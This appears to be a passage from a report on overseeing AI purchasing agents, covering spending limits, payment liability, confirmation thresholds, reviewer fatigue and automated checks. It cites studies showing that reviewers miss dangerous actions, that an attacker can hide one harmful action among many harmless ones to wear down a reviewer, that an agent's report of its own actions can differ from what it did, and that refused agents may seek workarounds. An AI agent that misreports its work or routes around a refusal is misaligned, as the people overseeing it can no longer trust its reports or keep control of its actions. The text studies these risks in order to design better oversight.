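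A firm should be careful about borrowing the $15,000 figure for an agent. The mistaken order for ten laptops comes to exactly $15,000, so it would just pass. The threshold also exists largely to save officials' time, because asking three suppliers for quotes on a cheap item can cost more than it saves. An agent can collect quotes in a few minutes at little cost. A firm could reasonably require an agent to get several quotes for anything over $200, even if its staff can spend much more without quotes.

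### Who pays when an agent overspends

Suppose someone gives an agent their payment details and asks it to spend no more than $100, and it spends $400. In the United States, the person's right to get the money back depends on how the agent paid. A law firm's alert on Mondaq sets out the rules:

| Payment | Main rule | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer bank account | Regulation E | The consumer bears the loss, because they gave the agent access |
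| Consumer credit card | Regulation Z | The payment probably counts as authorised, but the consumer can dispute goods that don't match the agreement |
| Business payment order or any wire transfer | Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code | The customer bears the loss if the bank followed the agreed security procedure |

Under Regulation E, a transfer by an agent counts as authorised if the consumer gave the agent the credentials, even when the agent goes beyond what the consumer wanted. Once the consumer tells the bank that the agent no longer has permission, any later transfers it makes count as unauthorised. Someone who disables a misbehaving agent should therefore tell the bank as well as the agent's provider.

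Regulation Z's test is whether whoever made the payment had actual, implied or apparent authority. Apparent authority means, roughly, that the cardholder gave others good reason to think the agent could act on the cardholder's behalf. The test arguably covers payments by an agent that exceeds its instructions. Consumers can still dispute charges for goods that they didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed. If they succeed, the merchant usually bears the loss. This is consistent with the remark by Visa's Ramesh that ordinary chargeback rules would cover shoes in the wrong colour.

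These card rights are mainly for consumers. The firm in the running example would have to rely more on suppliers' return policies, its contract with the card issuer and the card network's rules. For business bank payments, Article 4A puts the risk on the firm even if nobody there authorised the payment, as long as the bank acted in good faith and its security procedure was commercially reasonable. The procedure can confirm that an instruction came from the firm's software, but it won't detect that the software ordered ten laptops by mistake.

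#### Claims against the agent's provider

A user who can't recover the money from a bank may seek it from the company that supplied the agent. US payment law doesn't settle this dispute, so a court would look at what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist.

Mondaq's alert gives the example of an agent that books a connecting flight that meets all the user's stated conditions but leaves only an hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The user could argue that they obviously wanted a journey they could complete, and the provider could answer that the agent followed every instruction. A spending cap wouldn't help if the ticket were cheap.

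Visa requires companies that offer agentic payments to register with it, verify the user's instruction, enforce limits that match what the user delegated, and keep records of each transaction. Mastercard has also issued rules or guidance for such payments. According to Mondaq, a company that follows the networks' rules will probably avoid their fines, but a customer can still sue it for breach of contract.

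Merchants also face a risk, because customers who merely dislike what the agent chose may claim the goods didn't match the agreement. Large merchants can use contracts to pass some of this cost to the agent's provider, but small ones often lack the bargaining power. Some might respond with stricter return policies, which would make agents' mistakes more expensive for everyone who uses an agent.

The new EU regulation doesn't seem to help much when a customer's own agent makes an honest mistake, such as ordering the wrong printer. It requires a full refund when a fraudster impersonates the customer's payment provider, but a mistaken order involves no impersonation. In fraud cases, the customer has to report the fraud promptly to the provider and the police, according to The Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026).

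#### A written limit as evidence

Dubey notes that in India, the account holder remains liable for delegated payments. Lukka (2026), in *BFSI Summit*, reports that Nirav Kamdar, chief technology officer at Amazon Pay, suggested a different division of liability at a conference. In his version, the customer could be responsible if they failed to set suitable limits. If they gave clear consent and the agent went beyond it, the regulated company responsible for the agent could have to pay.

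Under that approach, if a user set a limit of ₹3,000 a week and the agent spent ₹5,000, the user would have a claim to the extra ₹2,000. Without a limit, the user might have no claim. A written limit would therefore protect the user even if the software failed to enforce it.

Some cases would still be hard. Sakhuja's *When AI starts spending, India needs a new grammar of consent* describes an agent that exceeds a weekly budget because it reads two instructions separately. If the user told it on Monday to spend up to ₹3,000 on groceries and on Wednesday to spend up to ₹1,000 on snacks, it isn't obvious whether the total is ₹3,000 or ₹4,000. Sakhuja argues that India needs a default liability rule, and that each payment should leave a record of what the user asked for and how the agent interpreted it.

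Mondaq's alert likewise advises companies to record what the user reviewed and approved, when, and under what conditions, not just that the user ticked a box. The signed mandates in Google's AP2 protocol would provide much of this evidence, but they can't include conditions the user didn't think to mention.

### How recovery changes the limit

The first daily limit for the purchasing agent was $333, on the assumption that the firm would get nothing back from a bad purchase. If it can recover some of the money, the same $1,000 loss budget supports a higher limit. With a gap of up to three days between checks, the results are:

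| Share the firm can't get back | Daily limit | Most the agent can spend before the check |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $333 | $1,000 |
| 50% | $667 | $2,000 |
| 20% | $1,667 | $5,000 |
| 10% | $3,333 | $10,000 |

Mistakes in estimating the share lost matter more when that share is low. If the firm expects to lose 10% and actually loses 20%, a three-day fault costs $2,000, twice the budget. The firm also has to pay the whole bill before any refunds arrive. At the $3,333 limit, it could be without $10,000 for several weeks, which might be a bigger problem than the final loss.

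The share depends on staff time and shipping as well as the seller's refund policy. Suppose a supplier keeps 15% of the price of returned goods, each return takes $10 of staff time, and shipping costs $5 for a cable and $20 for a laptop.

| Item | Price | Kept by supplier | Shipping | Staff time | Total lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cable | $40 | $6 | $5 | $10 | $21 | 52.5% |
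| Laptop | $1,500 | $225 | $20 | $10 | $255 | 17% |

The firm loses a larger share on the cable because shipping and staff time come to $15 for the cable and $30 for the laptop, which costs more than 37 times as much. Using the cable's 52.5% for all returnable goods would give a daily limit of about $635. The agent's small and medium purchases average $560 a day, so on an ordinary day it could buy the chairs without asking. The firm could check its estimate by sending back a few items from each main supplier and seeing how much money it gets back.

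An average recovery rate can be misleading if the firm either wins a dispute and gets everything back, or loses it and gets nothing. If it wins 80% of the time, it loses 20% of the disputed money on average, which suggests a limit of $1,667 a day. But if one fault produces $5,000 of purchases from a single seller, the firm has a one-in-five chance of losing it all. A firm that can't afford to lose more than $1,000 should keep the $333 limit for purchases like these.

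Bank transfers and other irreversible payments have to fit within the same loss budget as returnable goods. If the firm allows $100 a day in transfers and expects to lose 20% on returnable goods, the transfers use $300 of a $1,000 budget over three days. The remaining $700 covers the expected losses on about $1,170 a day of returnable purchases. Raising the transfer limit by $10 a day would mean lowering the limit on returnable purchases by $50 a day.

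## Deciding when a person must confirm

How much money a firm can get back from a bad purchase also affects which purchases a person should confirm. Every confirmation request takes a reviewer's time, but it saves money only when the reviewer stops a bad purchase. The firm should ask for confirmation when the expected saving is larger than the cost of asking.

### The confirmation formula

On average, a request saves the firm

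chance the purchase is bad × share of its value lost × catch rate × amount

Setting this equal to the cost of asking gives the confirmation threshold:

T = cost of asking / (chance the purchase is bad × share of its value lost × catch rate)

Suppose a confirmation request takes three minutes of someone's time, which costs $2 at $40 an hour, and the firm loses 80% of the value of a bad purchase. If 5% of a new agent's purchases are bad and the reviewer catches half of them, the threshold for requiring confirmation is $2 / (0.05 × 0.8 × 0.5) = $100. If the firm later finds from the agent's record that only 1% of its purchases are bad, the threshold rises to $500.

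If the reviewer catches only 13.6% of bad purchases, the thresholds rise to about $370 and $1,840. A worse reviewer should see fewer purchases because each review is worth less. But the purchases that skip review are no safer, so a firm that raises its threshold for this reason needs another protection, such as a lower daily limit.

After paying for the reviewer's time, the firm in the running example saves or loses these amounts each week, compared with never asking:

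| Threshold | Requests a week | 5% bad, half caught | 5% bad, 13.6% caught | 1% bad, half caught | 1% bad, 13.6% caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 40 | +$36 | −$48 | −$57 | −$74 |
| $100 | 10 | +$72 | +$5 | −$2 | −$15 |
| $500 | 2 | +$56 | +$12 | +$8 | −$1 |

Asking a person to confirm a single $40 order costs more here than it saves. Each request costs $2, and even a reviewer who caught every bad order would save only $1.60 per request on average.

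#### What the formula leaves out

Reviewers also refuse good purchases. In an experiment by Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, people who had to approve every action of a simulated assistant refused 5.9% of the actions that their task required. If each wrongly refused purchase costs the firm the 5% gain from the two-month model, the threshold becomes

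T = cost of asking / (chance bad × share lost × catch rate − chance good × share of good purchases refused × gain lost)

For the new agent with a 50% catch rate, this raises the threshold only from $100 to about $116. For the agent with 1% bad purchases, it raises the threshold from $500 to about $1,850. If the reviewer for that second agent also catches only 13.6% of bad purchases, asking for confirmation is never worthwhile, because refusing good purchases does more harm than stopping bad ones prevents. A firm can reduce this harm by making refused purchases easy to resubmit.

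The formula also treats large orders as no more likely to be bad than small ones. Typing errors in the quantity make orders bigger, so an unusually large order is more likely to be a mistake. If a firm has never bought more than one laptop at a time, an order for ten has far more than a 5% chance of being wrong.

Waiting can cost money too, for example if a price expires before anyone answers. The firm should add that to the cost of asking.

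### How many bad actions people catch

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study of how often people refuse dangerous commands. Claude Code is a coding agent that used to ask its user before running most commands. In the study, 1,053 paid professional testers worked with it in a test environment. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

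The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated check's catch rate stayed the same throughout.

These results may understate how well a firm's buyers would do. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured. Anthropic published the figures when it made the automated check the default, so it was also justifying a change to its own product. Low stakes alone don't explain the fall within a session, because the stakes didn't change. But the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked quickly.

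Yan's experiment is closer to shopping, and the participants did much better. In it, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a scripted day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve every action stopped about 60% of those actions. But 35% of them approved $12 travel insurance and 32% approved a $25 airport lounge pass, though nobody had requested either.

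The reviewers spent 142 seconds on 18 requests, or about eight seconds each. At $40 an hour, that is nine cents per review. With reviews this quick and a 60% catch rate, the new agent's confirmation threshold would be about $4, so the firm should confirm almost everything the agent buys.

A firm's reviewer probably can't match that speed and accuracy. The participants had just read the task, so they could easily tell that a lounge pass wasn't part of it. Someone who approves office purchases may have to ask the accounts department whether it wanted 12 chairs. Bad actions were also common in the experiment, at 39% of the total, and nobody was spending real money. In Anthropic's study, each tester saw a single dangerous command among dozens of ordinary ones, which is more like reviewing an agent that is usually right. Neither study gives a catch rate that a firm can adopt without adjustment.

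### How approval habits change

Claude Code's users approve 97% of individual permission requests, according to Anthropic. That alone doesn't prove that they approve without reading, because if 1% of the requests were bad, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. The low catch rate in the test is much stronger evidence.

When the agent presents a plan instead, users reject it 39% of the time. They may read plans more carefully, or they may find more that they want to change. Rejecting a plan also wastes little effort, because the agent hasn't done the work yet.

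As users gain experience, they also become more likely to skip manual approval altogether. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of their sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often while it worked, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

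Anthropic concludes that experienced users now monitor agents instead of approving each action, and that governments shouldn't require approval for every action. The data also fit other explanations. Experienced users may give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction, and some may have changed a default setting because it annoyed them. Anthropic adds that code is unusually easy to test, and that the shift may be slower in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

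Monitoring also works less well for irreversible payments than for code, because a programmer who sees an agent editing the wrong file can stop it and restore the old version.

Long experience with an agent doesn't necessarily mean that its user trusts it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, argues that repeated approvals may instead come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver.

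Habitual approval has contributed to losses. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files.

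### When more requests make reviews worse

A new agent makes more mistakes, so the formula sets a lower threshold for it and the reviewer gets more requests. But people tend to review less carefully when they have more to review, so past some point, asking for confirmation more often lets more bad purchases through.

In the running example, a person reviews $4,600 of purchases a week with a $100 threshold and all $5,800 with a $0 threshold, which is 26% more money. If reviewing everything also reduces the catch rate by more than about a fifth, say from 50% to 39%, the firm stops less bad spending than before, so the $0 threshold is worse even if the reviewer's time is free.

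*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates this effect for coding agents. The simulated reviewer is perfect up to a certain number of requests, its capacity, and then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches 60% of dangerous actions at the 45th request and 20% from the 65th. In a test on 125 deliberately difficult actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through when the reviewer saw every action. Under the best policy, which sent 64% of the actions to the reviewer, 42% of the dangerous ones got through.

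An attacker can exploit the same weakness by hiding one harmful action among many harmless ones. When the system sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, an attack with 50 harmless actions had a 40% chance of success. When it sent only 26%, the attack failed with fewer than about 100 harmless actions.

Turan assumed that the reviewer tires and did not measure it, so the simulation can't show where the turning point lies for real people. It probably isn't at 40 purchases a week, which is eight a day, far from 50 in one session. A firm whose agents make 400 purchases a day has much more reason to worry about reviewer fatigue.

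When an agent rarely makes bad purchases, the reviewer may stop expecting to find any, even if requests are so infrequent that fatigue is unlikely. For example, if the agent sends two requests a week and 1% of them are bad, the reviewer would see about one bad purchase a year, after approving roughly a hundred good ones.

#### Older research on complacency

Psychologists found similar problems with automation long before AI agents. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), distinguishes two. Complacency means, roughly, that people don't check an automated system enough, and it occurs when other tasks compete for their attention. Automation bias means that they rely too heavily on the system's advice, so they overlook problems it didn't flag or follow wrong recommendations.

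Complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as beginners. Simple practice doesn't overcome complacency, and training or instructions don't prevent automation bias, which can also affect teams. So a firm shouldn't expect much from emailing reviewers a reminder to be careful, or from adding a second approver who sees the same screen.

Complacency is linked to competing tasks, so a buyer who answers confirmation requests between phone calls is prone to it. The firm could reduce this risk by setting aside 20 minutes a day for reviews, with an exception for urgent purchases.

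Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing agents also weakens the skills that oversight needs. A buyer who hasn't personally ordered anything for two years may no longer know what a decent office chair costs. Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, rotating reviewers between tasks, and regular practice without AI. One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results for the user to judge, while an agent asks for permission to act, often partway through a plan the user has to keep track of. Much of their evidence concerns writing, programming and older automation, so it isn't clear how quickly a purchasing reviewer would lose these skills.

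### Making a request easier to judge

Even an alert reviewer can't catch a mistake that the confirmation request doesn't reveal. A request to approve a $90 order looks harmless unless it also shows that the agent has already placed nine others like it that day. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) makes the general point that the information needed to judge an agent's action may lie outside the action itself.

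A useful purchase request would show:

- what the person asked for, next to what the agent wants to buy
- the quantity, unit price and total commitment, including later payments
- the usual quantity and price for that item
- other recent orders for the same thing
- whether the firm can return it, and until when

*Let the Agent Do It?* also suggests showing people whether they can undo an action. A reviewer could then spend less time on a returnable chair and more on a non-refundable flight.

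The details a person confirms should come from the order itself, because an agent's description of its work can be wrong. In a small study by Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), *When Should Users Check?*, the most frequent error was a mismatch between what the agent reported doing and what it had done. In one case, the agent's activity list recorded a click on July 4 as the start date, but the screen showed July 9.

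### Approving plans and batches

Reviewing small purchases together once a week can be worth the cost even when reviewing each one separately is not. The agent's 30 small orders come to $1,200 a week. If 5% are bad and the firm loses 80% of their value, bad orders cost the firm $48 a week on average. A weekly review that takes 15 minutes and costs $10 is worthwhile if the reviewer catches more than about 21% of the bad orders.

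A list also makes some mistakes easier to see, such as the same cable ordered on Monday, Tuesday and Thursday. But a reviewer can miss one bad order among 29 good ones, and the purchases have to wait for the review. The wait is fine for printer paper, which the firm can order a week ahead, but not for a replacement laptop charger.

Plans are useful when one purchase depends on another. An agent that chooses the wrong motherboard for a computer may then buy memory and a case to match it, and checking only the final basket means redoing most of the work. Zhou and colleagues developed a model for such tasks. Earlier work by Horvitz had used expected benefits and costs to make single decisions of this kind, much like the confirmation formula. Their model covers a series of steps in which one mistake spoils everything after it:

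1. The user checks the result so far.
2. If something is wrong, the user goes back through the steps since the last check to find the first error.
3. The user tells the agent how to correct it.
4. The agent redoes the work from that point.

The program then chooses the checkpoints that minimise the expected total time. In one five-step example, the first two steps each succeed 70% of the time and the others 85% to 90%. After the user has verified the first step, the best times to check are after steps two, three and five. The program therefore checks more often where the agent is less reliable.

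In a test with 48 people and three simulated tasks, including filling a shopping cart, 81% preferred intermediate checks to a single check at the end. Participants also finished 13.5% faster with the intermediate checks. The model assumes that people recognise an error when they check, but in Anthropic's small study, participants missed an existing error in five of 40 trials. Two of those trials involved hotel bookings, where it wasn't always clear what counted as an error. For example, one agent had picked a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport links.

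Approving a plan protects the firm only if the system compares each payment with the plan and sends any departure back to a person.

### A delay before the purchase goes through

The firm could also let a purchase go ahead after a delay unless someone cancels it. Yan suggests a short countdown for reversible actions, though the experiment didn't test one. The agent might announce at 10 a.m. that it will order six chairs at 3 p.m. This gives buyers a chance to monitor the agent and interrupt it, as experienced Claude Code users do, before it spends any money.

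Suppose the reviewer reads a random half of the notices and catches half of the bad purchases among them. The catch rate is then 25% and the average cost of asking is $1, so the threshold for a new agent is still $100. A delay therefore doesn't make each minute of review more productive, but it does let good purchases go through when nobody answers. It works better if the reviewer can tell from the subject line which notices deserve attention.

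If nobody answers, bad purchases go through, as they do under an "allow and log" rule. The firm should therefore count only working hours toward the delay, or make the delay longer than the longest period when nobody is checking. For irreversible payments, it is safer to treat silence as a refusal, as the Reserve Bank of India's draft rule does.

### An automated first review

In Anthropic's study, the automated check was far better than people at stopping dangerous commands. Suppose a similar check reviewed 1,000 of a new agent's purchases, 50 of them bad. If it caught 89% of the bad purchases, it would stop about 45. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. At that rate, it would also block about four of the 950 good purchases.

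A person would then review about 49 blocked purchases over 25 weeks, or two a week, and most of them would be bad. Only five or six bad purchases would remain among the roughly 950 that passed. If a reviewer caught half of those five or six, the confirmation threshold for the purchases that passed would rise from $100 to about $870.

That may be too optimistic about the check. The earlier version missed 17% of a small sample of 52 dangerous actions that Claude Code had taken or tried to take in real sessions. At that rate, eight or nine bad purchases would remain and the threshold would be about $560. In the cases it missed, the check had usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a request to clean up some code changes doesn't give permission to overwrite their history. A purchasing check might similarly treat a request to "sort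 out the new starter's desk" as permission to buy a $900 chair.

It may also be too optimistic about the person. In the test, the automated check let 116 of the dangerous commands through, and the testers stopped only six of those. Adding their review to the automated check would have raised the catch rate from 89% to 89.6%. Having a person check everything a second time therefore adds little if that person is as inattentive as the testers were.

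People may not judge the blocked purchases well either. In another version of Yan's experiment, a model approved eight of the 18 actions and sent people the other ten, including all seven that went beyond the task. Although most of the actions they saw were bad, the participants stopped only 54% of the bad ones, slightly less than those who reviewed all 18. For small purchases, the firm could refuse whatever the check blocks without asking a person.

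When an action is refused, Claude Code tells the agent, which looks for another way to do the task. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, it asks the user. Cursor, a company with its own coding agent, uses a similar system. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that this system blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats lead to an interruption. Before Cursor introduced it, some business customers had roughly 40% of actions blocked.

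An agent that looks for another way to make a refused purchase can cause trouble. If the check refuses a $900 chair because nobody needs one, the agent may find an $850 chair elsewhere. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that users can see such workarounds as overreach when they objected to the purpose of an action rather than to one particular step. The refusal should therefore specify whether the problem was the seller, the price or the item.

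The check should also judge the order without reading the agent's arguments for it. Anthropic gives its check the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes.

### Planted test cases

A firm can also use the planted errors that Weber and Taneja suggest for a trial to estimate its own catch rate, and it needs only a few of them. If the reviewer catches 10 out of 20, the true rate is probably between 27% and 73%, which puts the new agent's threshold between about $70 and $185. In the running example, the same ten purchases a week go to a person at every threshold in that range.

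The planted orders should resemble the mistakes the agent makes, because a reviewer who notices an order for 400 staplers may still miss a duplicate cable order. The system must also keep planted orders from reaching the supplier, even if the reviewer approves them.

Tests may make people more alert, but probably not to everything. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated plant with an automatic system that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. Some experienced missed alarms during training, while others were only told that the system might fail. The first group was less complacent about the alarms and overlooked fewer problems, but was just as likely as the second to accept a wrong diagnosis. Planted orders might likewise teach a buyer to look for mistakes the agent didn't mention, without making the buyer more sceptical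 of the agent's reasons for a purchase.

Mitchell and colleagues also favour planted errors, and suggest that a reviewer who misses one could be given a break or retraining. They warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance, and that reviewers may try to score well on the tests instead of reviewing well. A reviewer who loses a bonus for each missed test has a good reason to refuse anything unusual, and would therefore refuse more good purchases.

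### Asking can replace a decision

Firms may also use confirmation to avoid deciding what they want. In a third version of Yan's experiment, 35 people set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or reading private information. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. When the assistant later asked about actions beyond the task, they approved two-thirds of them. Overall, the share of these actions they stopped was about 20 percentage points lower than for people who had set no rules, yet they didn't feel less in control.

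The experiment doesn't show why they approved so much. They may have felt that their rules already protected them. In any case, if a firm knows that its agent should never buy gift cards, it should block those purchases instead of asking someone to confirm each one.

### Green's critique of human oversight

Green (2021) objects more broadly in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, which examines 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that call for people to oversee algorithms, for example when a judge uses a risk score to decide whether to release a defendant before trial. According to Green, most research suggests that people can't reliably do what these policies expect. The policies therefore create a false sense of security, which makes it easier to adopt a bad algorithm. When something goes wrong, the blame can fall on the person who approved the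 decision instead of on the vendor or the agency.

Managers in a firm might similarly give a poorly tested agent a high limit because a buyer approves its big purchases, and then blame the buyer for missing one bad order among 500.

Purchasing decisions are easier to oversee than bail decisions, however, because a buyer can find out how many laptops the firm needs, while a judge can't look up whether a defendant will commit a crime. The firm also bears most of the loss from a bad purchase, so it has more reason to notice when its reviews don't work than an agency whose mistakes harm other people.

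Green would require agencies to justify in writing why they should use an algorithm at all, with evidence that any human oversight works. The public would then review that justification before the agency could use the algorithm. A firm could apply a simpler version before it relies on confirmation. Whoever proposes the threshold would have to state the catch rate the threshold assumes and show the results of planted tests. If reviewers miss most bad purchases in those tests, the firm should reduce what the agent can buy or improve the reviews before it raises any limits.

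Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that the person who approves a purchase should not benefit from it or have a target for how many requests to clear. In a small firm, the person who wants a new laptop is often also the one asked to approve it, so the firm should send that request to somebody else.

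## What a clean record proves

In the running example, the confirmation threshold was $100 if 5% of the agent's purchases are bad and $500 if 1% are. Suppose the agent has made 300 purchases and nobody has found anything wrong with them. Before using the $500 threshold, the firm needs to know whether this record is enough evidence that the rate of bad purchases is as low as 1%.

### The rule of three

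If a share p of purchases go wrong, the chance that one purchase is fine is 1 − p. If the purchases are independent, the chance that n in a row are fine is (1 − p)^n. The firm can look for the fault rate at which a clean record this long would be a 5% fluke:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

After n purchases without a fault, the firm can be 95% confident that the fault rate is below about 3/n, a bound known as the rule of three.

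| Purchases without a fault | Fault rate is probably below | Time in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 1.5 weeks |
| 300 | 1% | 7.5 weeks |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 75 weeks |

A record of 300 clean purchases is just enough to show with 95% confidence that an agent's fault rate is below 1%. An agent with a true fault rate of 1% would have only about a 5% chance of producing such a record, so a firm that tried 20 of these agents should expect one to pass. The number of clean purchases needed is about 3 divided by the fault rate for 95% confidence and 4.6 divided by the fault rate for 99%, which raises the requirement from 300 to 460. If the firm finds one fault, it needs about 470 purchases in total to be 95% confident.

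The true rate could be far below 1%, but the record can't show that. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) calculates that an observer who knows only that a program has run for some time without failing should give even odds that it will fail before it has run for as long again. By the same reasoning, a firm that knows only about the 300 clean purchases should put the chance of a fault in the next 300 at about half.

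### Large purchases are rare

The agent makes 320 purchases in eight weeks, but most of them are for cables and paper. The firm learns much less about the expensive ones:

| Typical price | Purchases in eight weeks | Fault rate is probably below |
|---|---|---|
| $40 | 240 | 1.2% |
| $200 | 64 | 4.6% |
| $1,500 | 16 | 17% |
| All | 320 | 0.9% |

Laptops account for more than half the money, but one laptop order in six could be going wrong. At two laptop orders a week, the firm would need almost three years to bring that possible error rate down to 1%.

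The 0.9% for all purchases also holds only while the agent keeps buying the same mix of things. Zhao (2026) argues in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that two users of the same software can see very different failure rates because they ask it to do different things. He cites GPT-4o, which scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another. A user who asked nine questions of the easier kind for every one of the harder kind would get about 87% right answers, and a user with the opposite mix would get about 59%.

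A firm can get more evidence about laptops by having the agent draft extra laptop orders that nobody sends. A hundred flawless drafts would lower the upper bound on the agent's fault rate in drafting them to about 3%. Zhao notes that testers can try the riskiest cases more often than they occur in practice, provided they correct for this when estimating the overall rate. The firm would therefore give the laptop fault rate a 5% weight in the overall estimate, however many laptop orders it tested.

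### Faults that nobody notices

A purchase with no reported fault isn't necessarily a good purchase. If the firm detects a share d of the faults, the rule becomes

p ≈ 3 / (n × d)

If the firm sees no faults in 300 purchases but detects only half of the faults that occur, the upper bound on the fault rate doubles from 1% to 2%. Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. If the firm noticed only that share of faults, the bound would be about 7.4%.

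Planted errors can help estimate d, but reviewers aren't the only people who find faults. Someone with nowhere to sit will notice a missing chair, whereas nobody may ever notice that the agent paid 12% too much for cables.

Other faults take time to appear. An unwanted subscription might not show up until the next card statement, a month later. The firm shouldn't count the latest month's purchases as clean yet, which removes about 170 of the 300.

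The record also needs to include purchases that a reviewer refused. If a reviewer stops a mistaken order for ten laptops, the firm loses no money, but the agent has still made the mistake. Counting only completed purchases would make an agent look better the more carefully people supervised it. Someone should later check whether the refused order was wrong, because reviewers refuse good purchases too.

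Faults may be harder to spot in better models. Zhao describes research on three families of language models in which the versions trained to follow instructions were correct more often. But they declined fewer questions and gave more wrong answers that seemed plausible. People overlooked some of those errors, especially on difficult questions. A firm that measured d with last year's agent may therefore overestimate how many faults it catches now.

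The log's level of detail also matters. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied logs that record each failure of a self-driving car's safety monitor but not whether the monitor braked for no reason or failed to brake when it should have. They found that such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. A purchasing log should likewise distinguish an order the agent needlessly held back from one it should never have placed.

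### Faults that come together

The rule of three assumes that each purchase is an independent test. But a firm learns little more from 30 orders for the same cable from the same supplier than from one, because an agent that can handle the first can probably handle the rest.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that attempted 370 tasks from only 46 code repositories. The first estimate of the uncertainty was too narrow because it assumed that all the tasks were independent.

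A common rough correction divides the number of purchases by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of purchases in each group and r is how strongly results within a group are correlated, from 0 to 1. Suppose the 300 purchases came from 30 suppliers, ten from each, and r is 0.3. They then provide about as much evidence as 81 independent purchases, and the bound rises from 1% to 3.7%. If each supplier's orders always succeed or fail together, r is 1 and the bound is about 10%.

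*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) lists several reasons why failures cluster. A program may receive a run of similar inputs that all trigger the same fault, its internal state may be corrupt after the first failure, or conditions may keep getting harder. An agent that loses track of what it has ordered could fail in the second way and might repeat the mistake all day.

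They also found that, in some situations, a perfect record justifies less confidence than a record with a few failures. The likely explanation is that very reliable software produces a long clean run, but so does software that works for a long time and then fails repeatedly. A few isolated failures make the second kind less likely. A spotless record is therefore not proof that failures will come one at a time.

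#### Copies of the same model

A firm with ten agents can record 300 purchases in under a week, but if the agents run on the same model, they share its flaws. Suppose each agent has a 1% chance of losing $300 on any given day. The firm's average loss is $30 a day whether or not the agents fail together. But if one shared flaw causes all the failures, the firm loses $3,000 on one day in a hundred, a loss that would be practically impossible in a single day if the agents failed independently.

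Using different models for the purchasing agent and the automated check helps less than it may seem. Littlewood and Strigini explain that independently written programs tend to fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose one purchase in ten is hard, and the agent and the check each fail on a random 10% of the hard ones and never on the easy ones. Each then fails on 1% of all purchases, and both fail together on 0.1%. That is ten times the 0.01% a firm might expect from multiplying the two 1% rates.

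### One loss against a thousand clean purchases

A firm can't judge from the fault rate alone whether an agent is worth using. In the running example, the average purchase costs $145. If the firm gains 5% by using the agent, that is $7.25 per purchase, or $7,250 for a thousand clean ones. An order for ten laptops instead of one costs $13,500 more than it should. If the firm can't return the extra laptops, that one mistake cancels the gains from about 1,860 purchases, or almost 11 months of work.

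Now suppose one purchase in 1,000 turns into such an order. The agent loses the firm $13.50 per purchase on average, nearly twice what it gains. It still has a 37% chance of making 1,000 purchases in a row without the mistake. A manager who sees that record would probably want to give the agent more freedom, even though the firm would be better off without the agent.

To be 95% confident that the mistake is rare enough for the agent to pay for itself, the firm would need about 5,600 clean purchases, which would take 140 weeks. A cap of two laptops per order takes a minute to set and reduces the most the mistake can cost from $13,500 to $1,500. The agent then pays for itself if it makes the mistake less than about once in 207 purchases. To be equally confident of that, the firm needs only about 620 clean purchases, which would take 15.5 weeks, over two years less than without the cap.

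Engineers use the same approach with far more dangerous systems. Littlewood and Strigini describe a British nuclear power guideline that let nobody assume safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed more safety had to get it from separate protective mechanisms.

### When testing would take too long

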